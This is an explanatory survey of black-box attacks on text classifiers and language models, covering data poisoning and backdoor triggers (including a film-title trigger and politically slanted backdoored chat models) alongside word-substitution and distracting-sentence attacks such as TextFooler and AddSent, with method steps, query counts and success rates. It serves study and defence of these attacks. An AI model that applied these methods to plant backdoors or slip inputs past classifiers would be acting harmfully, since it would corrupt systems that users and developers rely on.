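# Changing what a language model predicts on chosen inputs: data poisoning and adversarial text under black-box access

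## What the attacker can change, what the attacker can see, and what counts as success

Data poisoning and adversarial text are two ways to make a language model give wrong outputs on inputs an attacker chooses. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters some of the model's training examples. With adversarial text, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and rewords its input. Both can work under black-box access, where the attacker cannot see the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and can only query the model, add data to its training set, or both. Most commercial models give outsiders no more access than this. Researchers first studied these attacks on the spam filters of the early 2000s and have since moved on to the large language models behind chatbots and software agents.

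A sentiment classifier is about the simplest system that can show both attacks. It classifies a film review as positive or negative. Its developers collect reviews that people have labelled, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs match as many of the labels as possible. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings, so training on one phrase can change the output for another.

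Developers rarely train such a classifier from scratch. They start with a model that has already been through pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it briefly on the labelled reviews. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a pretrained model called RoBERTa on 67,439 labelled excerpts from film reviews. The resulting classifier was right on 94.8% of the excerpts held back for testing. Large language models go through the same two stages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into a helpful and harmless assistant. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training.

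### Whose text changes

An adversarial input is a text that someone has altered so that the model gets it wrong. To make one, the attacker must control at least part of what the model classifies. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) describe four things an attacker may do when a classifier picks from a list of described options: write part of the text, add words to an option's description, add a new option, or change how the characters are encoded while the text looks the same to a reader. They also distinguish targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, which aim at any wrong answer, though the two are the same when the classifier has only two classes.

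Having to control the text seriously limits an attacker. A film studio that wants a market-research firm to count more positive reviews gains little from clever wording, because the public writes the reviews. With poisoning, the studio could instead plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be the title of the studio's own film. Wallace and colleagues did this with a James Bond title, and they stress that the texts of "regular benign users" would then produce the error, with no further action by the attacker.

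A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. This is true when the trigger is something nobody would type by accident, such as a nonsense token, because the attacker then has to insert it into every text. But the attacker doesn't need to control the test data if the trigger is something people already use. In *BadLingual* (2025), the trigger is the language of the query, so everyone who writes in the chosen language gets the planted behaviour. The attacker then can't control when the backdoor is activated or who notices it.

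### What the attacker sees when the model is in use

Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, sort attacks on deployed text models by what the attacker can find out about the victim. With score access, each query returns the model's probabilities. Suppose a review gets 0.97 for negative. The attacker deletes one word and the figure drops to 0.90, while deleting a different word only brings it to 0.96. The attacker now has a good idea which word to replace, though the verdict has not changed once. Most score-based attacks proceed like this, according to *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020): they find the words with the most influence on the score and swap them for similar ones. Zang and colleagues trained an attacking program that had this drop as its reward,

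r = P(y | x) − P(y | x′),

where x is the original text, x′ the text after a substitution, y the correct class and P the probability that the victim model assigns to it.

Under label-only access, each query returns only the predicted class, so the attacker cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless edit. Zang and colleagues therefore had to replace the reward with a fixed penalty of −1. To make up for the lost information, they first trained their program against a surrogate, a model they owned and could query as often as they liked. They were relying on transfer, which occurs when an attack designed on one model also works against another.

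Zang and colleagues also tried both kinds of access on commercial services, attacking Microsoft's Azure sentiment service using its scores and MeaningCloud using only its labels. A query took about a second, and a hundred cost about 20 cents. An earlier score-based method had needed more than 2,000 queries per text on average. At those rates, attacking a single review would take over half an hour and cost over four dollars. Zang and colleagues stopped at 300 queries. A success rate for this sort of search means little without the query limit, and their success rates were quite low when the limit was very small.

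An attacker querying a chatbot often sees only generated text and has to infer the verdict from it. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different verdicts, and one query may not show whether an edit worked.

Some attackers cannot query the model at all, such as someone who can submit only one essay or job application. Zang and colleagues call these attacks blind. Existing blind attacks make random character changes, paraphrase the text, or add distracting sentences, and most have disappointing success rates. A surrogate model helps here too, if an attack that works on it also works on the target.

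### What the poisoner chooses and knows

An attacker who can add training examples may not be able to choose their labels. Someone who posts a film review with a star rating supplies both the text and the label, but someone whose text goes to paid annotators supplies only the text and has to rely on clean-label poison, meaning examples whose labels look correct to a human reader. Cui, Yuan and colleagues note in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022) that poison with consistent labels is stealthier, but that the model has more trouble learning the trigger from it. Labels are rarely an issue in pretraining, because the text itself supplies the words to predict, and anyone who can edit a public web page may be able to contribute some of that text.

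According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), it is enough for a poisoner to know which corpus the developers might use, without knowing anything about the model's internals. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor any of the existing training data. They tested a face recognition system, not a text model. Around 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 clean ones, a poison share (the poisoned fraction of the training data) of less than 0.01%, gave a success rate above 90%. Other work had assumed far more control. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives 10% or 20% as the poison share a backdoor attacker typically needs. According to the same paper, poisoning aimed at specific inputs requires knowing those inputs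 in advance, which is often unrealistic.

The attacker in Wallace and colleagues' work falls somewhere in the middle, lacking the victim's parameters but needing some knowledge of its dataset and architecture (the network's design). NIST would call this grey-box knowledge, and reserves "black-box" for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes another grey-box case, probably common in practice, in which the attacker can get the pretrained model the victim builds on but not the fine-tuning data. Poisoners who know neither the parameters nor the architecture can still design a trigger on a surrogate model, as in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025).

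### The outside poisoner and the malicious builder

These poisoners are all outsiders who slip a few examples into somebody else's training set. A malicious model builder, by contrast, controls all of the data and the training procedure, and the victims are the people who later download or use the model. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) consider a builder who fine-tunes a model to give slanted answers on a political topic and then uploads it to a sharing site such as Hugging Face.

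The outsider has to keep the share of poisoned examples low, because the developers may notice, while the builder can poison every example. Das and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model, to answer negatively about a chosen topic. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for negativity. The score was 0.13 before any poisoning. When the topic was the company OpenAI, ordinary fine-tuning gave scores of 0.15 at a poison share of 5%, 0.14 at 50% and 0.58 at 100%. Testing only the shares open to an outsider would therefore suggest that the attack does not work. Another method, which trains on slanted answers written by the stronger model GPT-4, reached 0.51 at 5% and gained nothing from more poison. The share matters a great deal for some attacks and hardly at all for others, and it is not obvious beforehand which attacks depend on it.

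Defences also transfer poorly from one kind of attacker to the other. Das and colleagues note that a defence that works at a 5% poisoning rate may be good enough against an outsider, but the result is little evidence that it works against a builder, who is free to poison far more. A developer who suspects poison can search the training set and delete examples, but a person who has downloaded a finished model usually has no training set to search. An outsider's attacks are available to a builder, who, as Cui and colleagues observe, can use any poisoned dataset that an outsider could have released. A builder's attacks are not available to an outsider if they change the training objective or edit the parameters, since an outsider can do neither.

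| Attacker | Controls | Sees | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of inputs, score access | All or part of the text to classify | The probability of each class | A paid sentiment service that returns confidence scores |
| Writer of inputs, label-only access | All or part of the text | The predicted class | A filter that either accepts or rejects a post |
| Writer of inputs, generated text only | Part of the text that goes into a prompt | A written answer, which may vary between tries | A chatbot that grades or summarises documents |
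| Writer of inputs, no queries | The text, once | Nothing from the victim; perhaps a surrogate | A single essay or job application |
| Outside poisoner who chooses labels | A small number of examples with their labels | Perhaps the architecture or the public part of the data | Star-rated reviews; emails that users flag as spam |
| Outside poisoner who does not choose labels | A small number of texts | The same | Web pages that developers collect; texts that annotators label |
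| Malicious builder (white-box) | All the data, the labels and the training procedure | Everything, including the parameters | A model on a public sharing site |

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. For a backdoor, Chen and colleagues write it as Pr(f(x) = t), the probability that the model f assigns the attacker's target class t to an input x that carries the trigger, and they give 90% as an example of a high value. *BITE* (2022) counts only texts whose true class differs from the target class. Without this restriction, if the target class were positive and half of the triggered reviews were already positive, a poisoning that had no effect would still score around 50%.

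Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked. A backdoor that lowered clean accuracy would soon be noticed, so the attacker wants it to stay the same.

Take 1,000 ordinary reviews and 100 negative reviews that mention the film. Before the poisoning, the classifier gets 948 of the ordinary reviews right and mistakes, say, 6 of the other 100 for positive. Afterwards it gets 947 of the ordinary reviews right and labels 49 of the 100 positive. Clean accuracy has gone from 94.8% to 94.7%, and the attack success rate is 49%. Apart from the 6, which is invented, these rates are the ones Wallace and colleagues report for 50 poisoned examples that never mention the film. (With 50 examples that do mention it, all 100 come out positive.)

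The model made 6 errors before the poisoning, so the poison did not cause all 49. One could report the rise of 43 percentage points, or follow Khan and P and count success only over items the model gets right when nothing has changed. That leaves 94 reviews, and if the original 6 errors persist, 43 of the 94 have flipped, or about 46%. All three figures are reasonable, but one paper's 49% should not be compared with another's 46% unless both use the same denominator.

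The example also shows why clean accuracy is a poor way to detect a backdoor. Over all 1,100 reviews, accuracy would have fallen from 94.7% to 90.7%, a drop someone might notice. But no normal test set has one review in eleven about the same film. If the film came up once in a thousand reviews, a backdoor that worked every time would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Near-trigger accuracy is how often the model still behaves correctly on inputs that contain a feature similar to the trigger but not the trigger itself. Souly and colleagues use it to measure how precise a backdoor is. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, had earlier measured the opposite, the rate of false triggering, on a classifier of film reviews. Their trigger was a full sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend.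 It produced the attacker's class on 95.97% of the reviews that belonged to the other class, and clean accuracy was 93.41%, against 93.46% for an unpoisoned model. When they inserted only the part about watching with friends, it set off the backdoor 94.41% of the time. The part about last weekend did so 92.65% of the time, and the part about the cinema 39.59%. The unpoisoned model made the same error on about 6% or 7% of the reviews. A tester who recorded only the success rate and clean accuracy would have rated this backdoor reliable and well hidden, even though almost any review that mentioned going with friends could have set it off.

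## Attacks on spam filters, 2004 to 2012

By 2004, spammers were padding their emails with innocent words to get past spam filters, a form of adversarial text. Many filters also learned from the mail their users received, including the spammers' own, so spammers could poison the training data. These filters were simple enough that one can follow an attack on them by hand.

### Adding innocent words

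The most popular filter was naive Bayes. It gives every word a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate email, and adds up the weights of the words in a message:

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legit)].

The filter blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. (It is "naive" because simply adding the weights assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class, and they don't.)

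Suppose the threshold is 0 and a spam message has a total of 3.0. A word that is about one and a half times as common in legitimate email as in spam has a weight of −0.4. Adding seven such words lowers the total to 0.2, so the filter still blocks the message. Adding an eighth lowers it to −0.2, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them by logistic regression.

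A spammer who cannot query the filter has to guess which words have negative weights. Random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them. Very common English words helped, but the spammer needed roughly a thousand or more. The best guesses were words that are common in public collections of English text and rare in spam. With the best collection for each filter, 112 of these words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against the maximum entropy filter. But the best collection for one filter was the worst for the other, and with the worst collection the spammer needed 257 and 735 words respectively.

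A spammer with a test account behind the filter can do better, even if the account shows only whether each message arrived. Using this label-only access, Lowd and Meek changed a legitimate email into a spam email one word at a time until the filter blocked it. The resulting message was probably only just over the threshold. They then tried adding dictionary words to it one by one, and any word that got the message through had to have a negative weight. A longer search found the words with the largest negative weights by testing which of them could cancel out various spam words.

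| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No queries, best word list | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Best good words | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms, but nine added words were enough to get a spam message past it. Training had given some words very large weights, and a spammer who can query the filter will find those words. When Lowd and Meek forced the weights to be smaller, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

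### Reverse-engineering a linear filter

Both filters are linear classifiers, meaning that they compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who wants to get a particular spam message past any linear classifier by changing as few words as possible. The attacker starts with one message that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts, and can send it queries. Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can always find a version that the classifier accepts with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

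Their algorithm starts from the accepted message, which differs from the ideal spam in many words, and works back towards the spam. It undoes any unnecessary change, and replaces two changes with one wherever the filter still accepts the result. It stops when neither step is possible. Suppose it stopped with 21 changes when 10 different ones would have been enough. No 20 of the 21 are enough, so if we group 20 of them into ten pairs, at least one pair contributes less than a tenth of what is needed. The best of the other 10 changes contributes at least a tenth, so the algorithm could have swapped the pair for that change and would not have stopped.

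The attacker does not need to learn all the weights. Deciding whether a given word can ever affect how the filter classifies a message is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

On the Hotmail filters, the algorithm did better than its guarantee. More than half the time it made at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and at worst it made 50% more. It needed many queries, though far fewer than trying everything would take. The median was 261,000 queries for naive Bayes with a dictionary of 23,000 words, and 9,000 for the maximum entropy filter with a list of 1,000 random words. In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against the maximum entropy filter, the attack could not start because swapping words in the body of the email did not reveal any word's effect.

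Whether thousands of queries are too many depends on how much spam the spammer could then deliver. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to get ten million past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

### When the filter adapts

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They ruled out detecting lists of unrelated words, since a spammer could copy paragraphs that contain the words from the internet, or have a language model write sentences around them. Before retraining, the most effective good words cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on messages that contained such words, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. The test somewhat favours the filters, because the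 spammer could not search for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can search.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a spammer and the filter's designer. Each change to a message lowers the spammer's utility, and getting the message through raises it. A designer who knows these amounts can work out how the spammer would disguise any given spam. For each incoming message, the resulting filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that one, and uses the sum to help decide whether the message is spam.

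Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before tampering and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The adversary-aware filter missed 93. Both sides had unusually good information, however. The designer knew the spammer's costs, and the spammer knew every weight in the original filter but did not suspect that the designer had prepared for an attack.

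The spammer and the filter never reached an equilibrium over repeated rounds. If the spammer used a word heavily in one round, it stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped it in the next. The word then looked innocent again, and the spammer resumed using it.

Other researchers split each email into segments and classified the segments as a collection, a defence described in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025). Innocent words in one segment then do less to offset the spam in another.

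### Poisoning SpamBayes

Retraining also gives spammers a new way to attack the filter, because they write part of the new training data. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two early tests in which common words lowered a filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other. The filter became more likely to block legitimate email.

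*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) presents two attacks on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. In both, the attacker only sends emails, which the victim labels as spam and uses to retrain the filter. Because the labels are correct, this is clean-label poisoning. One attack aims to make the filter block so much legitimate email that the victim turns it off, and the other aims to make it block a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

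SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w)),

where s(w) is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h(w) the share of legitimate emails that do. Suppose a word occurs in 2 of 1,000 spam emails and 40 of 1,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.002 / 0.042, or about 0.05, which is strong evidence that an email is legitimate. The attacker now sends 100 emails containing the word, and the victim labels them as spam. The word occurs in 102 of 1,100 spam emails, or 9.3%, and its score rises to 0.093 / 0.133, or about 0.70. It has become evidence of spam, although it is as common in legitimate email as before and nobody has labelled anything wrongly. As a naive Bayes weight, it would have gone from −3.0 to +0.8. Forty attack emails would have been enough to push the score past the neutral value of 0.5. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words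 towards a default value, but this makes little difference to a word that has occurred in 142 emails.)

In the dictionary attack, the attacker knows only the language of the victim's mail and puts an entire dictionary in each attack email. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, each containing 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email. Such a small share is enough because most words are rare. After the attack, each of the 90,000 words occurs in at least about 2% of the spam, so any of them that occurs in less than 2% of legitimate email now points towards spam.

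The 1% is a share of messages, however, and each attack email is very long. When the attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set.

The focused attack uses much shorter emails but requires some knowledge of the message the attacker wants to block. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and let the attacker guess some of the words in each. With 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. (The paper gives the 300 as 16% of the training emails, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 attack emails, an attacker who guessed half the words succeeded 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

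Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new email and rejects the email if it lowers the filter's accuracy too much. This caught every dictionary attack email and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not detect the focused attack, which targets a message that has not arrived yet and may not change how existing mail is classified. Their other defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to compensate for the higher scores. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate email as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as unsure.

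Spammers have also tried to poison Gmail's filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as not spam, hoping that the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Nelson and colleagues had not let their attacker mislabel spam in this way, but had noted that doing so could make attacks more powerful. Bursztein does not say how well the attempts worked, so they show that spammers consider poisoning worth the effort but provide little evidence of how often it succeeds. To limit the damage, Bursztein recommends that developers cap how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, and compare each new version of a classifier with the previous one before relying on it.

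### Computing the most harmful example

It is easy to see what to put in a poisoned email for SpamBayes, because the score of each word depends only on how often that word occurs in each class. A support vector machine (SVM) is harder to reason about. It places a boundary between two classes so as to leave as wide a margin as it can, and one new training example may shift the whole boundary. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, were the first to use gradients to find an example that does a lot of damage. Their attacker chooses a point x_c, with a fixed label, to maximise

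L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k)),

where f is the SVM trained with the poisoned point included, and the sum runs over validation examples x_k with correct labels y_k of +1 or −1. L is large when the SVM gets many of these examples wrong or nearly wrong.

Moving the poisoned point also changes the trained SVM, which makes the effect on the loss harder to calculate. Biggio and colleagues used the optimality conditions that a trained SVM satisfies. If the point moves slightly, the solution has to shift to keep satisfying them, and they could calculate the change in loss from this shift. The attack copies an example from one class and gives it the other label. It then moves the example a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest, retrains the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops growing.

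The experiments used images of handwritten digits, not text. In the runs that Biggio and colleagues show in detail, adding one poisoned image to 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The results varied a lot with the choice of training images. The attacker also knew the learning algorithm and all the training data. Biggio and colleagues call this generally unrealistic, but suggest that an attacker could use similar data from the same source instead.

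An attacker using this method against a spam filter would face two further obstacles. The attacker chose the label in these experiments, but a spam filter's users label its email. The calculation also produces a list of feature values, which the attacker would still have to turn into an actual email. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the awards committee of a leading machine learning conference considered the paper describing the method one of the earliest and most impactful on poisoning. Wallace and colleagues later posed the same kind of nested problem for neural text models, in which the attacker chooses examples based on how training on them would change the victim's model.

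### What carried over to neural models

Developers of neural models still train on data that outsiders supply. Wallace and colleagues point out that labels often come from users, for example when they flag an email as spam, and that often nobody inspects the data by hand. Attackers can also still query a model with little effort, although its provider can make the queries less useful. Bursztein advises providers to withhold confidence values and limit how often anyone can test a system, but adds that such limits have helped create a black market in accounts and IP addresses.

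A linear spam filter adds up word scores, and each word has the same weight in every message. A spammer who has found thirty words that lower the spam score can therefore paste them into every email. Additive word scores did not carry over to neural networks, where a word's effect depends on the words around it and their order, so a word that helps one message past the filter may not help another.

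Good words can still work on neural filters, though. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) chose words that helped spam get past an SVM and added them, alone or in whole sentences, to spam for filters built on the neural language models GPT-2 and BERT. Both filters were susceptible. But they processed at most 32 tokens of each message, so words added near the beginning would also have pushed some of the spam past that limit, and it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the words themselves.

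SpamBayes scores each word separately, which also limited the poisoner. An attack email raises the scores only of the words it contains, so a victim who notices that a word's score is wrong can search the training data for that word. Neural networks don't score words separately, which is why the James Bond backdoor of Wallace and colleagues could work without any poisoned example containing the film's name.

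## Finding harmful word changes by querying the model, 2017 to 2026

A word's effect in a neural network depends on its context, so an attacker usually has to run a new search, with new queries to the model, for each text. The first large test of such attacks, in 2017, added text to the model's input. Most later attacks replace existing words.

### Distracting sentences

In 2017, the best reading comprehension models were approaching human scores on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs whose answers are always phrases from those paragraphs. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it, so the correct answer stayed the same.

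The main method, AddSent, builds the sentence in four steps. First, a program alters the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. For example, a question about the ABC division that handles domestic television distribution becomes one about the NBC division that handles foreign television distribution. The program then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as a different person's name. Next, it applies about 50 grammatical rules to turn the altered question and fake answer into a statement. Finally, crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the real answer. This leaves up to five versions. The attacker tries each on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

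AddSent needs only a few queries and doesn't use the model's probabilities. AddOneSent needs no queries, because it adds one of the corrected sentences at random. AddAny needs thousands of queries and the model's probabilities for the possible answers. It starts with ten random common words and ignores grammar. For each position in turn, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected score the most. For a ten-word question, one pass tests 30 candidates at each of ten positions, which takes 300 queries. A search that never succeeds makes three passes with one string of words and three more with each of five strings, or 5,400 queries in total. AddCommon works the same way but doesn't try the words of the question.

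Jia and Liang measured the damage with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. They ran all four variants on four models:

| Variant | Access it needs | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | None | 76 |
| AddCommon | Scores, thousands of queries | 46 |
| AddOneSent | None | 43 |
| AddSent | Answers only, a few queries | 31 |
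| AddAny | Scores, thousands of queries | 7 |

They then ran AddSent on twelve more models they had not used while developing it. Across all sixteen, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and every model lost a large part of its score. People's F1 fell much less, from 92.6 to 89.2 with AddOneSent and to 79.5 with AddSent. The drop with AddSent is larger partly because it keeps the worst of several answers, so it also counts people's ordinary mistakes.

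When a model failed on AddSent, its wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The models were matching words from the question and overlooking the changes that made the sentence irrelevant. Training one model on similar sentences raised its F1 against AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4, but the retrained model scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the fake answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

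### Replacing words with the help of scores

Word replacement exploits the opposite weakness. The attacker tries to keep the meaning the same and looks for a change of wording that the model takes too seriously. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a score-access attack that later papers often use for comparison. It begins by deleting each word in turn and giving it an importance score:

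I(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without w),

where P(y | x) is again the victim's probability for the correct class. If deleting a word is enough to change the predicted class, TextFooler adds the rise in the new class's probability, which moves that word up the ranking. It leaves out very common words such as "the".

TextFooler then takes the most important word and looks up the 50 words closest to it in a set of embeddings. Jin and colleagues used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Without that adjustment, words like "good" and "bad" would be close together because they occur in similar contexts.

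TextFooler drops candidate replacements that are not the same part of speech as the original word. It also uses a separate model to compare the altered text with the original, and drops the candidate if the two are not similar enough. It then queries the victim model with each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the predicted class, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct class the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

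Suppose a review has 20 words and the classifier gives in after three replacements. The attacker needs one query for the original, 20 for the deletions and 50 for the candidates at each of the three words:

1 + 20 + 3 × 50 = 171.

For reviews of about this length, Jin and colleagues measured an average of 166 queries against BERT. The close match is partly luck, since the filters remove some candidates before the attack queries the model with them, and some reviews need more than three replacements.

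Their BERT had 110 million parameters, and they fine-tuned it separately for each task. They attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset:

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News topics (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
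| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

In SNLI, the model decides whether a short second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Older networks without BERT's pretraining did even worse. One network's accuracy on the long film reviews fell from 89.2% to zero after an average of 524 queries.

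The ranking step accounts for much of the attack's effect. When Jin and colleagues chose the same share of words to replace at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the short film reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. The similarity filter weakens the attack and increases the number of queries it needs. Without the filter, accuracy on these reviews fell to 6.2% and the average attack needed only 131 queries. These results don't show whether texts that pass the filter keep their meaning.

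Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real news article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake one as real. The average for the news articles doesn't show this difference, which matters because an attacker trying to get fake news past a filter has to make fake articles look real.

### Genetic search and substitutes from a language model

TextFooler never reconsiders a word it has replaced. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier attack that keeps many altered versions of the text and combines them. The attacker starts with 60 copies. In each copy, the attacker picks a word at random and replaces it with the best of up to four synonyms, judged by the victim's scores. In each generation, the copies closest to fooling the victim are the most likely to become parents. A new copy takes each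 word at random from one of its two parents, and the attacker then changes one more word. The best copy is always kept for the next generation. The search ends when a copy fools the victim or after 20 generations.

This works better than a greedy search but takes many queries. On film reviews, the genetic search fooled an LSTM, an older type of neural network, 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the same word-changing step greedily, without a population, worked 52% of the time. Alzantot and colleagues do not report the number of queries, but 60 copies with four candidates each come to about 240 queries per generation, or close to 5,000 for a search that runs to its last generation.

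Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler had a higher success rate than the attack by Alzantot and colleagues and changed a smaller share of the words. Against an LSTM on film reviews, it succeeded 99.7% of the time and changed 5.1% of the words. The comparison is loose because each group trained its own LSTM, and Alzantot and colleagues cut the reviews to 100 words and counted any attack that changed more than 20% of the words as a failure.

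Both groups also tried retraining the attacked model on altered texts, with little success. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of them to the training data. The retrained model classified nearly all of those correctly, but it was as easy to fool on new texts as before. Jin and colleagues had slightly more success, raising BERT's accuracy under attack on the short film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%.

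*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) uses a language model to predict which words would fit at each position, instead of taking substitutes from a fixed list of synonyms. A fixed list ignores the sentence, so a word with several senses can get a substitute for the wrong one. The word to be predicted is usually hidden from the language model, but with "cat" hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. BERT-Attack therefore leaves the word visible, which pulls the predictions towards words of similar meaning. The language model also processes the sentence only once, instead of once for every hidden word. It still does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so BERT-Attack removes antonyms with a dictionary when the task is to classify sentiment.

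The attacker runs this language model privately, so its predictions do not count as queries to the victim, but the attacker still has to test the candidates on the victim. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) found that BERT-generated substitutes did not significantly improve success or the number of queries compared with synonyms from a dictionary.

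### Finding the important words more cheaply

Deleting every word of a 200-word review in turn takes 200 queries before the attacker has tried a single substitute. Belde and colleagues reduce this number by starting with larger pieces. If the review has ten sentences of 20 words each, the attacker first deletes each sentence in turn, which takes ten queries, and then each word of the most important sentence, which takes 20 more. The promising word found after these 30 queries is not always the most important one in the review, and if replacing it is not enough, the attacker needs more queries to find the next.

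The total saving is therefore much smaller than this example suggests. In attacks on a fine-tuned DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) using long film reviews, ordinary word-by-word deletion needed 425 queries per successful attack and worked 99% of the time. Starting with sentences needed 362 queries, 15% fewer, and worked 98% of the time. The paper's headline saving of about 25% is relative to an earlier shortcut that repeatedly halves the text and needed 484 queries, more than plain deletion. The paper's "dynamic" method, which learns from sample texts how many pieces to cut a text of a given length into, needed 456 when used alone.

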